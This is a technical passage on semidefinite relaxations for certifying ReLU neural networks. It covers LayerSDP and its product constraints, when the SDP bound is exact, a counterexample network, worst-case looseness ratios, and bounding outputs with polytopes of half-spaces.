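Adding the line helped verify more images. On a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the SDP without the line verified fewer images than a linear program at perturbations of 0.03 to 0.04 per pixel, and LayerSDP verified more than both. On another classifier, MLP-Adv, LayerSDP verified 91% of images and took 160 seconds per image. The older SDP had a reported rate of 82% and took 3,974 seconds per image.

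Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio (2022), in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*, added products to LayerSDP. For a value x in one layer with bounds l and u, and a neuron in the next layer with output y between 0 and its upper bound h, the new inequalities are

y(x − l) ≥ 0,  y(u − x) ≥ 0,  (h − y)(x − l) ≥ 0.

The inequality z(1 − x₁) ≥ 0 in the small example is of this form. Two layers of 100 neurons each have 30,000 such products, so the method adds only some of them, starting with the pairs with the largest weights. In random networks with 4 to 10 hidden layers, the first 20% of the products gave most of the improvement, and the improvement grew with depth.

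The main comparison used the first 100 images of a handwritten-digit test set and at most 20% of the products. Both methods in the table computed the neuron bounds with interval arithmetic. The attack limit is the share of images for which a search found no misclassified perturbation, and no sound verifier can verify a larger share.

| Network | Attack limit | LayerSDP | With products | Seconds per image, LayerSDP | Seconds per image, with products |
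|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Adv | 94% | 80% | 88% | 2,164 | 3,622 |
| MLP-LP | 80% | 80% | 80% | 145 | 159 |
| MLP-SDP | 84% | 80% | 84% | 4,373 | 11,141 |
| 5 hidden layers of 100 | 91% | 60% | 82% | 1,900 | 3,297 |
| 8 hidden layers of 100 | 86% | 22% | 56% | 7,119 | 10,800 |

The two deeper networks gained the most, but their solver time rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7. For the network with five hidden layers, adding the products helped more than tightening the bounds on the neurons. Replacing interval arithmetic with a tighter method of computing bounds raised LayerSDP's rate from 60% to 75%, while adding the products alone raised it to 82% and doing both raised it to 90%.

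Two of the headline figures need more care. Lan and colleagues report a rise from 35% to 70% for the network with eight hidden layers when both methods use the tighter bounds. The 35% comes from Batten and colleagues, who tested a perturbation of 0.026, whereas Lan and colleagues appear to list 0.015 for this network. Unless that is a slip, the two percentages are not directly comparable. The rise from 22% to 56% does not have this problem. The paper's abstract also cites an improvement from 0% to 82% on a much larger network, but simple interval bound propagation verified 80% of the images on that network, which was trained with a method designed to make interval bounds work well.

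Some of the products that Lan and colleagues left out might also tighten the bound. They regard the inequality qᵢqⱼ ≥ 0 for two neurons in the same layer as redundant because the SDP's matrix is positive semidefinite. Semidefiniteness guarantees qᵢ² ≥ 0 but allows negative entries off the diagonal. For example, suppose two neurons have pre-activations (1, −1) at one point and (−1, 1) at another, and both outputs are zero at both points. Averaged over the two points, these values satisfy the ReLU conditions and the line for bounds of ±1. But q₁q₂ equals −1 at both points, so requiring q₁q₂ ≥ 0 would exclude them.

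The experiments also do not test the remark by Fazlyab and colleagues about input–input products, because all the added products link one layer to the next. For a 784-pixel image, the full list contains 1,228,528 input products, compared with 784 in the usual encoding.

Before this work, *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) concluded that existing cuts brought no meaningful improvement in accuracy. Later SDP verifiers have tightened the relaxation in other ways. Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio (2023) add a nonlinear constraint to earlier relaxations. *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*, by Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, adds linear constraints based on eigenvectors and divides the problem into cases, which can provably shrink the gap to zero. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations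 for Neural Network Verification* (2025) still uses only one product of bounds for each input and neuron.

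## For which input shapes is the bound exact?

Even for an ellipsoid, the bound on the output can be loose, because the S-lemma covers only claims about the inputs. Whether the bound is exact depends on the shape of the input set, the weights, and whether the claim bounds the output from above or below. Several theorems identify cases where the bound is exact for single neurons, boxes and balls. The theorem for balls is too general as first stated, and a network with two inputs is a counterexample.

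### A test with vectors

The collections of points that satisfy the constraints only on average, and so loosen the bound, can be described geometrically. For a collection of k points, we can represent each quantity as a vector of its k values, each divided by √k. The dot product of two such vectors is the average product of the two quantities, and the constant 1 becomes a unit vector e.

The semidefinite relaxation replaces each number in the verification problem with a vector. Products become dot products, and a number on its own becomes the dot product of its vector with e. For example, 1 − x² ≥ 0 becomes 1 − ‖v‖² ≥ 0, where v is the vector for x, and the claim y ≤ d becomes e·z ≤ d, where z is the vector for y.

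If every vector is a multiple of e, each quantity has the same value at all k points, so the collection is a single run of the network. The relaxation is therefore exact if it has an optimal solution in which every vector v is a multiple of e, i.e. |e·v| = ‖v‖. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) applies this test to the SDP of Raghunathan et al., and Azuma et al. adapt it to DeepSDP.

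The two papers define "tight" differently. Zhang also requires the collinear solution to be the only optimal one, because otherwise an interior-point solver tends to return a mixture of solutions, from which it is hard to recover an actual input. For a certified bound, it is enough that one collinear optimal solution exists. DeepSDP is the dual of the relaxation, so its bound is exact only if the two problems also have the same optimal value. To establish this, Azuma and colleagues use a standard criterion, which requires that both problems have optimal solutions and that the dual's optimal solutions form a bounded set.

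### One neuron

Let t be the vector for a neuron's pre-activation and z the vector for its output. The three ReLU conditions become

e·z ≥ 0,  e·z ≥ e·t,  ‖z‖² = z·t.

The equation places z on a sphere that has the segment from the origin to t as a diameter. Its centre is t/2 and its radius is ‖t‖/2, so the farthest it reaches in the direction of e is

max e·z = ½(e·t + ‖t‖).

The bound is exact when t is collinear with e, because it then equals the ReLU of e·t. Otherwise, ‖t‖ is larger than |e·t|, so the relaxation overestimates the output.

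Suppose the pre-activation ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u. The usual product of bounds becomes

‖t‖² ≤ (l + u)(e·t) − lu.

The quadratic constraint implies e·t ≤ u. If the centre of the interval is non-negative, it also implies ‖t‖ ≤ u, so the neuron's output cannot exceed u and the bound is exact. If the centre is negative, reducing t's component along e allows t to be longer. On [−5, 1], the output is largest when t has length 2 and its component along e is ¼. The output is then ½(¼ + 2) = 9/8, the loose bound found earlier for this interval.

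The upper bound is exact unless −l > 3u, so it is exact on [−3, 1] and loose on [−5, 1]. The same calculation applies to a neuron with several inputs that range over a box or a ball, if l and u are the true minimum and maximum of its pre-activation.

The one-neuron theorem of Azuma and colleagues assumes one input, one hidden neuron and one output, and an interval centre x̂ that satisfies x̂ ≥ −b⁰. When the input weight is 1, this condition makes the pre-activation non-negative at the centre. The calculation above shows that the condition is sufficient for an exact upper bound on the output, but stricter than necessary.

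When the condition fails, one product of an input bound and a neuron inequality repairs the bound. Since x ≤ u and y ≥ 0, the product y(u − x) is non-negative, and

u(u − y) = (u − y)² + y(u − x) + (xy − y²)

proves y ≤ u on any interval with u > 0.

### Boxes whose neurons share few inputs

If each input feeds only one neuron, the constraints for a one-layer network over a box separate by neuron, so the SDP bound is the sum of the one-neuron bounds. Azuma and colleagues describe this case in their abstract as a box with a diagonal weight matrix. Their theorem takes W⁰ to be the identity, but rescaling the inputs reduces any diagonal matrix with nonzero entries to that case. The theorem also requires the one-neuron condition x̂ ≥ −b⁰ in every coordinate. Without it, a single coordinate with the range [−5, 1] can loosen the bound.

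A diagonal weight matrix is rare in practice, since a fully connected layer feeds every input to every neuron. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, allow some neurons to share inputs, but need a larger relaxation. They draw a graph whose nodes are the undecided neurons, which can be active or inactive on the box, and connect two neurons if they share an input. The diagonal case gives a graph without edges, while the new theorem allows each neuron to have at most one neighbour.

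Their relaxation has order 2, which means that the multipliers can be polynomials. Each inequality gets a sum of squares of linear functions as its multiplier, and each equation gets any polynomial of degree up to two. The bound is exact under these conditions:

- Each neuron without a neighbour satisfies one of the earlier one-neuron conditions.
- For each connected pair, the shared inputs affect both neurons only through one common weighted sum.
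- Each neuron in a pair also has private inputs, and these can switch it on or off whatever the shared inputs are.
- If the quantity to be bounded also involves the inputs directly, it does so only through the combinations that appear in the pre-activations.

Their worked example has four inputs in [−1, 1] and the output

ReLU(½x₁ + x₂) + 2 ReLU(−½x₁ + x₃) − ReLU(x₄) + ReLU(x₂ + 2).

The first two neurons share x₁, and the last neuron is always active. The true maximum is 6.5, at (−1, 1, 1, −1). An SDP solver found the order-2 certificate for the connected pair, with coefficient errors of at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁸.

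The basic relaxation cannot certify a bound of 6.5 here, even if it treats the last neuron as the linear function x₂ + 2. If it is the only alternative, the larger relaxation is therefore necessary. For example, let the vectors for x₁, x₂ and x₃ be unit vectors in a plane, at angles of 205°, −8° and 6° to e, and let the vector for x₄ be −e. These vectors satisfy the box constraints, and the formula for the largest output of a neuron gives a total of about 6.509.

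### Zhang's result for one hidden layer

Zhang studies the related problem of finding the smallest change to an input x̂ that brings the hidden layer's output into the Euclidean ball of radius ρ around a target output ẑ. The SDP gives a lower bound on the size of that change.

Zhang determines exactly when this bound is tight for one neuron. With x̂ = −1 and ẑ = 1, the relaxation is loose when ρ lies between ½ and 1. For ρ = 0.8, the output must be at least 0.2, so the nearest suitable input is 0.2, at a distance of 1.2 from x̂. The SDP bound is only 1.04. Its solution replaces the input with a vector of length 0.8 whose component along e is −0.28, so the vector is not collinear with e.

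For a layer ReLU(Wx), Zhang proves that the relaxation is tight if the output at x̂ already lies within ρ of the target, in which case no change is necessary. It is also tight if

ρ < ẑ_min / (2(1 + κ)) and ‖Wx̂ − ẑ‖∞ < ẑ_min² / (2ρκ).

Here ẑ_min is the smallest entry of the target, and κ = ‖W‖²‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖∞. For a vector, ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute entry, and for a matrix it is the largest sum of absolute entries in a row. Shifting the variables can absorb a bias. The inverse exists only if the rows of W are linearly independent, so the layer cannot have more neurons than inputs. Every entry of the target must also be positive and large compared with ρ. When W is the identity, κ equals 1 and ρ must be less than ẑ_min/4.

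These conditions exclude the half-space claims that verifiers usually handle. Zhang treats a half-space as the limit of a ball whose centre ẑ moves away as its radius ρ goes to infinity. The length of ẑ is then roughly ρ, but the theorem requires every entry of ẑ to exceed 2(1 + κ)ρ. Zhang reports that the relaxation is often loose for half-spaces.

Zhang's experiments on handwritten digits agree with this analysis. Zhang solved 1,000 instances for each setting and counted a solution as collinear if the largest eigenvalue of its matrix was more than 1,000 times the second largest. On a convolutional network, 100% of solutions were collinear for the first layer alone and 0% for two or more layers. For a single layer of a smaller network, the bound was most often loose at intermediate values of ρ, as the theorem suggests.

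Zhang explains the change at the second layer geometrically. With one layer, the output vector only has to lie in a ball around the target, and the shortest vector in that ball points along e. With a second layer, the ball becomes a region bounded by a hyperbola, where vectors that tilt away from e can be almost as short. Tilting the vectors can then give the relaxation a better objective value. This happens even for ReLU(ReLU(x)), which computes the same function as ReLU(x).

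### A ball on which the bound is loose

Azuma and colleagues state more generally, as a theorem in the April 2025 preprint, that the DeepSDP bound is exact for one hidden layer when the input set is an ellipsoid and the safe set is a polytope. The following network is a counterexample for upper bounds on the output.

Take the three unit vectors

w₁ = (1, 0),  w₂ = (−½, √3/2),  w₃ = (−½, −√3/2),

which point in directions 120° apart, and let

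f(x) = |w₁·x| + |w₂·x| + |w₃·x|.

Since |s| = ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s), this is an ordinary network with two inputs, one hidden layer of six ReLUs and no biases.

Since w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 0, the three numbers wᵢ·x add up to zero, so the largest of their absolute values equals the sum of the other two. Hence f(x) is twice the largest |wᵢ·x|. On the unit disc, |wᵢ·x| is at most 1, so the true maximum of f is 2, reached at x = w₁.

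For the SDP bound, let v₁ and v₂ be the vectors for the two inputs. The pre-activation wᵢ·x becomes the vector tᵢ = wᵢ₁v₁ + wᵢ₂v₂. The two ReLUs for |wᵢ·x| together contribute at most

½(e·tᵢ + ‖tᵢ‖) + ½(−e·tᵢ + ‖tᵢ‖) = ‖tᵢ‖,

so the SDP maximises ‖t₁‖ + ‖t₂‖ + ‖t₃‖. Expanding the squares gives

‖t₁‖² + ‖t₂‖² + ‖t₃‖² = (3/2)(‖v₁‖² + ‖v₂‖²).

On the unit disc, ‖v₁‖² + ‖v₂‖² ≤ 1, so the three squared lengths add up to at most 3/2. The sum of the lengths is largest when each equals 1/√2, which gives 3/√2 ≈ 2.121. The vectors v₁ and v₂ attain this value if they have length 1/√2 and are perpendicular to each other and to e.

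The relaxation allows more solutions because it can use more than one dimension. For example, three nonzero vectors of equal length can add up to zero in two dimensions but not in one.

A direct identity confirms that 3/√2 is certifiable. Writing aᵢ for |wᵢ·x|,

3/√2 − f(x) = (3/(2√2))(1 − ‖x‖²) + (1/√2) Σ(aᵢ − 1/√2)².

The neurons enter through |s| = 2 ReLU(s) − s, which turns the ReLU equation into |s|² = s².

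On the square [−1, 1]², the true maximum is twice the largest value of |w₂·x|, which is 2(½ + √3/2) = 1 + √3. The SDP allows v₁ and v₂ to have length 1 each. The squared lengths of the tᵢ then add up to at most 3, and their lengths also add up to at most 3. Perpendicular unit vectors v₁ and v₂ attain the bound of 3 on the sum of the lengths.

| Input set | True maximum | SDP bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
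| Unit disc | 2 | 3/√2 ≈ 2.121 | 1.061 |
| Square [−1, 1]² | 1 + √3 ≈ 2.732 | 3 | 1.098 |
| Disc of radius √2 around the square | 2√2 ≈ 2.828 | 3 | 1.061 |

Replacing the square with the disc around it leaves the SDP bound at 3. The ratio falls only because the disc contains inputs with larger outputs.

### Extra inequalities do not close the gap

The bounds stay the same if the user adds the remaining products of the square's input bounds. For example, (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) ≥ 0 becomes

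1 − e·v₁ − e·v₂ + v₁·v₂ ≥ 0,

and the left-hand side equals 1 because e, v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular to one another. The other three products of bounds on different coordinates also equal 1. On the disc, no further inequality about the inputs can help, by the S-lemma.

The slope constraints between neurons hold as well. In each of the three optimal solutions, the six pre-activation vectors t have a common length r, and the output vectors are z = ½(t + re). For two neurons with pre-activations t and t′ and outputs z and z′, the difference z − z′ is half of t − t′. Therefore

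‖z − z′‖² = ¼‖t − t′‖² ≤ ½‖t − t′‖² = (z − z′)·(t − t′),

which is the slope constraint in vector form.

Products of an input bound and a neuron inequality, which helped the network that returns the larger of its two inputs, make no difference on the square either. The product of z and 1 − xⱼ becomes ½(1 − t·vⱼ), which is non-negative because t and vⱼ are unit vectors. The solution also remains feasible when each neuron's output must lie on or below the straight line above its ReLU graph. At a pre-activation of zero, this line has a height of at least r/2 for all three input sets, and the neuron's output in the solution is exactly r/2.

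### Where the proof fails

In their proof for the ball, Azuma and colleagues split the relaxation into two stages and apply the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. In the lemmas behind the theorem, they treat two quantities, m and M, as fixed, although they note in the proof that both depend on the vectors in the problem.

The three-direction network shows how a step of this kind can go wrong. At the SDP optimum on the unit disc, every tᵢ has length 1/√2, so ‖tᵢ‖ = √2‖tᵢ‖². If one keeps the coefficient √2 fixed, the objective becomes

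√2(‖t₁‖² + ‖t₂‖² + ‖t₃‖²) = (3/√2)(‖v₁‖² + ‖v₂‖²).

This function has the same value, 3/√2, at the collinear solution v₁ = e, v₂ = 0, but this does not show that the relaxation is exact. The lengths of the tᵢ there are 1, ½ and ½, so the correct coefficients are 1, 2 and 2, and the actual objective is 2.

The counterexample concerns the April 2025 preprint. The journal version, published in 2026 in *Computational Optimization and Applications* under the title *Verifying robustness of neural networks with tight semidefinite relaxations*, may state the theorem differently. Azuma and colleagues still list the ellipsoidal case among the established results in their July 2026 paper on shared inputs, but they use it only for blocks with a single neuron, and the three-direction network does not affect those blocks.

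### Lower bounds are exact

The relaxation has no gap when it minimises a sum of ReLUs with non-negative weights over a ball. Let

f(x) = Σ cⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) with every cⱼ ≥ 0,

and take any solution of the relaxation, with input vectors v₁, …, vₙ. Their components along e define an ordinary input x with xᵢ = e·vᵢ. This input lies in the ball, because a component is never longer than the vector itself:

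Σ(xᵢ − x\*ᵢ)² ≤ Σ‖vᵢ − x\*ᵢe‖² ≤ ε².

The relaxation also requires e·zⱼ ≥ 0 and e·zⱼ ≥ wⱼ·x + bⱼ, so each output in the relaxed solution is at least the real neuron's output at x. The relaxed objective is at least f(x), which is at least the true minimum.

The weights and biases inside the ReLUs can be arbitrary, and the input set can also be a box. The argument relies on f being convex, because minimising a convex function over a convex set is easy. Maximising one is hard, and the three-direction network shows that the SDP does not always find the exact maximum. If the output weights have mixed signs, a lower bound can also be loose, because the relaxation then overestimates the outputs of neurons with negative output weights.

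### How loose can the bound be?

Networks of the form f(x) = Σ|wᵢ·x| have a known worst case when the input set is a ball or a cube centred at the origin. These networks can have any number of neurons and any weight vectors wᵢ, whose lengths can absorb any non-negative output weights.

Let B be the SDP bound on the unit ball and M the true maximum. As in the plane, B is the largest value of Σ‖tᵢ‖ over input vectors with ‖v₁‖² + … + ‖vₙ‖² ≤ 1. To compare B with M, let v₁, …, vₙ be optimal vectors and let g be a random Gaussian input with mean zero and covariances vᵢ·vⱼ. Then wᵢ·g is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation ‖tᵢ‖, so its average absolute value is √(2/π)‖tᵢ‖. Summing over i shows that the average of f(g) is √(2/π)B.

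Because f doubles when its input doubles, f(g) is never more than M‖g‖. The average length of g is at most the square root of its average squared length, which is at most 1. So √(2/π)B ≤ M, or

B/M ≤ √(π/2) ≈ 1.253.

In low dimensions the worst ratio is smaller, because the average length of g stays clearly below 1. This average is largest when the variance is the same in every direction. The sharper estimate gives the following worst ratios.

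| Number of inputs | Worst ratio on a ball |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.111 |
| 3 | 1.155 |
| 10 | 1.222 |
| 784 | 1.253 |

Networks with many weight vectors spread evenly over all directions come arbitrarily close to these values, so no smaller constant is valid. In the plane, m evenly spaced directions give a ratio of (m/√2) sin(90°/m), which is 1 for m = 2 (perpendicular directions), 1.061 for m = 3 and 1.082 for m = 4.

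For the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ, each vⱼ can have length 1, and the bound can be looser. Let dᵢ be the unit vector in the direction of tᵢ. Then

B = max Σ wᵢⱼ (vⱼ·dᵢ) over unit vectors, and M = max Σ wᵢⱼ xⱼsᵢ over signs xⱼ, sᵢ = ±1,

where both sums run over all i and j. The largest possible ratio of these two maxima, over all weight matrices, is by definition Grothendieck's constant. Its exact value is unknown but lies between about 1.67 and 1.783.

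The upper limit follows from an argument by Krivine that turns vectors into signs. For two unit vectors a and b and a random Gaussian vector g, the signs of g·a and g·b have an average product of (2/π) arcsin(a·b). The arcsine distorts the dot products, so Krivine first replaces the vectors vⱼ and dᵢ with new unit vectors whose dot products are sin(c vⱼ·dᵢ). A construction based on the power series of the sine makes this possible for c = ln(1 + √2) ≈ 0.881, the number for which sinh c = 1. The sine and the arcsine cancel, and the random signs have average products of (2c/π) vⱼ·dᵢ. On average they give the sum the value (2c/π)B, which cannot exceed M. Hence

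B/M ≤ π/(2c) ≈ 1.782.

The same constant appears in research on how sharply a network's output can change. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (2022) cites work on computing it, along with Nesterov's 1998 analysis of semidefinite relaxations.

The smaller constant for balls is some support for the view in *SDP-CROWN* that SDP relaxation is the preferred approach for ℓ2 perturbations. But the comparison holds only for this family of networks. Once some terms have negative weights, the ratio can be infinite. The function

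f(x) = |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁| − |x₂|

is never positive, so its maximum on the unit disc is 0. With the basic ReLU conditions, the SDP can take v₁ = v₂, with length 1/√2 and perpendicular to e. It can then set the output vectors for |x₁| and |x₂| to zero while |x₁ + x₂| contributes ‖v₁ + v₂‖ = √2. The best upper bound it can certify is √2.

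## How are the outputs enclosed by half-spaces?

A certified bound cᵀf(x) ≤ d confines the outputs to one half-space. To enclose them in a bounded region, the user picks several facet directions c₁, …, cₖ, certifies an offset dᵢ for each, and intersects the half-spaces. The result is a polytope that contains the reachable set.

### The offset as an unknown

For one hidden layer, substituting f(x) = W¹z + b¹ into the half-space claim gives the output term of the LMI, in the order x, z, 1:

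M_out = [0 0 0; 0 0 W¹ᵀc; 0 cᵀW¹ 2cᵀb¹ − 2d].

The offset d appears only in the bottom corner of the LMI's matrix. Raising d lowers that entry, so if the LMI holds for one offset, it holds for every larger offset with the same multipliers. Minimising d subject to the LMI is therefore an SDP, and its optimal value is the smallest offset that the chosen inequalities can certify.

Take the network with output (y₁, y₂) = (x, ReLU(x)) on [−1, 1]. Bounding each output from above and below takes four SDPs and gives the rectangle [−1, 1] × [0, 1], with area 2. The three directions (0, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 2) do better. Their offsets are 0, 0 and 1, and they enclose the outputs in a triangle with area ½. The first two bounds are the ReLU conditions y₂ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ y₁. The third has the certificate

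1 + x − 2y₂ = ½(1 − x²) + 2(xy₂ − y₂²) + ½(1 + x − 2y₂)².

The triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1) is the convex hull of the reachable set, the smallest convex set that contains it. Every intersection of half-spaces that encloses the reachable set therefore contains the whole triangle, including the point (0, ½), which the network never outputs. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) states more generally that exact maxima of cᵀf(x) in finitely many directions give an outer approximation of the convex hull of f(X).

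### One SDP per facet

Each half-space has its own LMI, with its own input and activation multipliers, so the k problems share no unknowns. Minimising the sum of the offsets is therefore the same as minimising each offset separately. The SDPs can run in parallel, and adding a facet does not change the others. Forcing all facets to share one set of multipliers would loosen the bounds, as it did for the network that copies its input.

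If one LMI certifies the offset d₁ in direction c₁ and another certifies d₂ in direction c₂, their sum certifies d₁ + d₂ in direction c₁ + c₂. The smallest certifiable offsets in all directions therefore describe a single convex set. As the user adds directions, the polytope shrinks towards this set, which contains the convex hull of the outputs but may be larger.

For the network (x, ReLU(x)) on [−1, 1], the limit set is the convex hull of the outputs, a triangle. On [−5, 1], the convex hull is a triangle with area 2.5, but the limit set for the usual constraints has area 23/6 ≈ 3.83 and reaches up to y₂ = 9/8. No choice of directions removes this excess. In *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2022) distinguish shape mismatch error, which comes from the choice of template shape, from propagation error, which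 comes from relaxing the network.

For checking a known claim cᵀy ≤ d, a single SDP in direction c gives a bound at least as tight as a polytope built from other directions under the same constraints. By linear programming duality, the maximum of cᵀy over the polytope equals μ₁d₁ + … + μₖdₖ for some non-negative weights with μ₁c₁ + … + μₖcₖ = c. Adding the facets' certificates with these weights proves the same bound in direction c, so the SDP's bound is no larger.

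### Why the directions are fixed in advance

The matrix S is linear in both c and d, so the condition remains an LMI if c becomes an unknown. However, the offset d alone is not a suitable objective to minimise, because multiplying c by a positive number multiplies d by the same number. Requiring c to have length 1 fixes the scale, but the set of unit vectors is not convex.

Minimising the area of the polytope is not a convex problem either. In a convex problem, the average of two optimal solutions is also optimal. The square [−1, 1]² can be described by the directions c = (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), all with offset d = 1. Swapping the directions in each opposite pair gives the same square. Averaging the two lists gives c = 0 and d = 1 for every facet, so each inequality becomes 0 ≤ 1, which every point in the plane satisfies.

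*A probabilistic interpretation of set-membership filtering* (2015) meets the same difficulty when enclosing other sets in polytopes. Convex optimisation gives the offset when the direction is fixed, but choosing the directions as well raises two further problems. Computing the exact volume of a polytope is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. A minimum-volume polytope may also not exist, since adding facets can always tighten the enclosure of a set such as an ellipsoid. The paper therefore uses a greedy algorithm. *Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020), which extends DeepSDP to control loops, requires the user to supply the directions and optimises only the offsets.

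To exclude a particular output y₀, we can treat the direction c as an unknown. Maximising cᵀy₀ − d subject to the LMI and ‖c‖ ≤ 1 is a convex problem. If the maximum is positive, the resulting half-space contains all the outputs but not y₀, and the maximum is the distance from y₀ to the limit set.

Khalife and colleagues also let the solver choose a direction when they verify ACAS Xu, a set of benchmark networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Two of the properties require that the first of five scores is never the smallest. The safe set is then a union of half-spaces rather than an intersection, so certifying one fixed half-space may be impossible even when the property holds. They look for non-negative weights λᵢ, not all zero, with

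λ₁(y₂ − y₁) + λ₂(y₃ − y₁) + λ₃(y₄ − y₁) + λ₄(y₅ − y₁) ≤ 0

on the whole input set. At each input, at least one other score must then be no larger than y₁, though it need not be the same score everywhere. If no weights work, they split the input set and try again on each part. They verified both properties for all the networks to which they apply.

### Choosing the directions

When the safe set is a known polytope, its facet directions are the best choice. A classifier with ten classes needs nine SDPs, each bounding the difference between one wrong class's score and the correct class's score. Bounding the scores separately can fail even for a trivial network. If f(x) = (x + 1, x) on [−1, 1], the first score is always 1 higher than the second. The separate bounds are 0 ≤ y₁ ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ y₂ ≤ 1, which also allow the scores (0, 1), where the second class wins.

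If the enclosure has to describe the outputs for some later use, the directions may not be given in advance. The coordinate axes are the simplest choice and give a box. Adding directions can tighten the enclosure. For example, suppose the network returns its two inputs unchanged and the input set is the unit disc. The certified offset is then 1 in every unit direction, so k evenly spaced directions give a regular polygon with area k tan(180°/k).

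| Facets, and SDPs to solve | Area relative to the disc | Distance from centre to corner |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 1.41 |
| 6 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 12 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

Doubling the number of facets cuts the excess area to about a quarter. The number of facets needed grows quickly with the number of outputs. A polytope that encloses the n-dimensional unit ball and has every corner within distance √2 of the centre must have at least 2^((n+1)/2) facets, which is about 47 million for n = 50. Hu and colleagues say that well-chosen facets can give very tight sets but can be prohibitively hard to find in higher dimensions, where they recommend ellipsoids.

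Directions chosen from sampled outputs can be better than the axes. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions in which the sampled outputs vary most and least, and bounding the outputs along them gives a rotated box. If the outputs fill a rectangle of length 4 and width 0.2 at 45° to the axes, the upright box has area 8.82 and the rotated one 0.8. The enclosure is valid even if the samples are unrepresentative, because the SDP certifies the offsets for any choice of directions. In experiments on general nonlinear systems, *Automatic Dynamic Parallelotope Bundles for Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems* (2021) found that directions from principal component analysis and from linear approximations of the system improved accuracy by an order of magnitude over static or random ones.

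Entesari and Fazlyab derive the directions from the network's weights instead. Suppose the polytope Cx ≤ d describes the values entering an affine layer y = Wx + b, and W is invertible. Then x = W⁻¹(y − b), so the rows of CW⁻¹ give the facet directions of the output polytope. For example, W = [2 1; 0 1] maps the square [−1, 1]² to a parallelogram with area 8. Half-spaces with these directions can enclose the parallelogram exactly, whereas the smallest axis-aligned box around it has area 12.

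If W is not square, the method replaces the inverse with the pseudoinverse, computed from the singular value decomposition of W. When a full-rank layer has more outputs than inputs, the method adds directions perpendicular to the range of W, which keeps the description of the layer's image exact. When the layer has fewer outputs than inputs, the directions are only a heuristic. After each ReLU layer, the method adds the direction −eᵢ for every neuron, because the ReLU's outputs cannot be negative. To limit the number of facets, it drops one of any two directions whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.98, meaning the angle between them is less than about 11°.

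Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on two control loops, computing the offsets by branch-and-bound rather than with an SDP. For a system with two state variables, the method solved 74 optimisation problems in 10 seconds, while the comparison methods solved four per time step. In their plots, the method's sets are much tighter, especially at later steps, but they report no areas. For a quadrotor with six state variables, the method solved 426 problems in 214 seconds, while a faster method with fixed directions solved 144 in 19 seconds.

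### DeepSDP's bounds and network depth

Even with well-chosen directions, the enclosure is loose if the offsets are loose. In the 2019 DeepSDP experiments, the certified offsets grew rapidly with depth. Fazlyab and colleagues compared methods on random networks with ten inputs and up to five hidden layers. The input box had half-width 0.2 and was centered at the point whose coordinates all equal 1. The table gives the average upper bounds over 100 networks at each depth and DeepSDP's average running time. The earlier SDP in the table is from Raghunathan and co-authors.

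| Hidden layers | Exact maximum | DeepSDP | Earlier SDP | Linear program | DeepSDP, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 | 8.3 |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 | 34 |
| 4 | – | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 | 79 |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3,004.9 | 165 |

DeepSDP's advantage grows with depth. The linear program's bound is 1.6 times as large as DeepSDP's at one hidden layer and 13.7 times as large at five, while the earlier SDP's bound goes from 1% larger to 22% larger. However, DeepSDP's bound more than quadruples with each layer after the second. Some of that growth reflects an increase in the exact maximum, which nearly doubled from one layer to two. If the maximum kept growing at that rate, it would be about 14 at five layers, far below DeepSDP's bound of 218.8, but the experiment has no exact values to test this.

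The running times are for one direction. Each SDP takes 165 seconds for a five-layer network, so enclosing the outputs in a six-sided polygon would take more than 16 minutes if the SDPs ran one after another.

Fazlyab and colleagues also enclosed the outputs of networks with two inputs and two outputs in polygons. With 100 neurons per layer and one to four hidden layers, the DeepSDP polygons were tighter than those from the earlier SDP, most visibly in the deeper networks. The slope constraints linking pairs of neurons similarly tightened six-sided polygons for smaller networks. Both results appear only as plots.

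### Tighter constraints in 2026

In May 2026, Khalife and colleagues kept the same facet-by-facet SDP but gave it a better description of the neurons. For tanh, they add quadratic inequalities fitted to particular stretches of the curve to the generic constraints y(x − y) ≥ 0 and 1 − y² ≥ 0. A convex quadratic program uses sampled points to choose the six coefficients of each quadratic function of x and y. The function should be above a positive margin at points on the curve and below a negative margin at selected points off the curve, and the program penalizes violations.

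A candidate fitted to samples may fail between them, so each one needs a separate proof. Khalife and colleagues divide the interval [−20, 20] into ten pieces and approximate tanh on each by a polynomial with a known error bound. They then look for a sum-of-squares certificate that the candidate is non-negative throughout the band around the polynomial, which contains the true curve. They found certificates for eight fitted inequalities, which they use together with 1 − y² ≥ 0 to describe each neuron.

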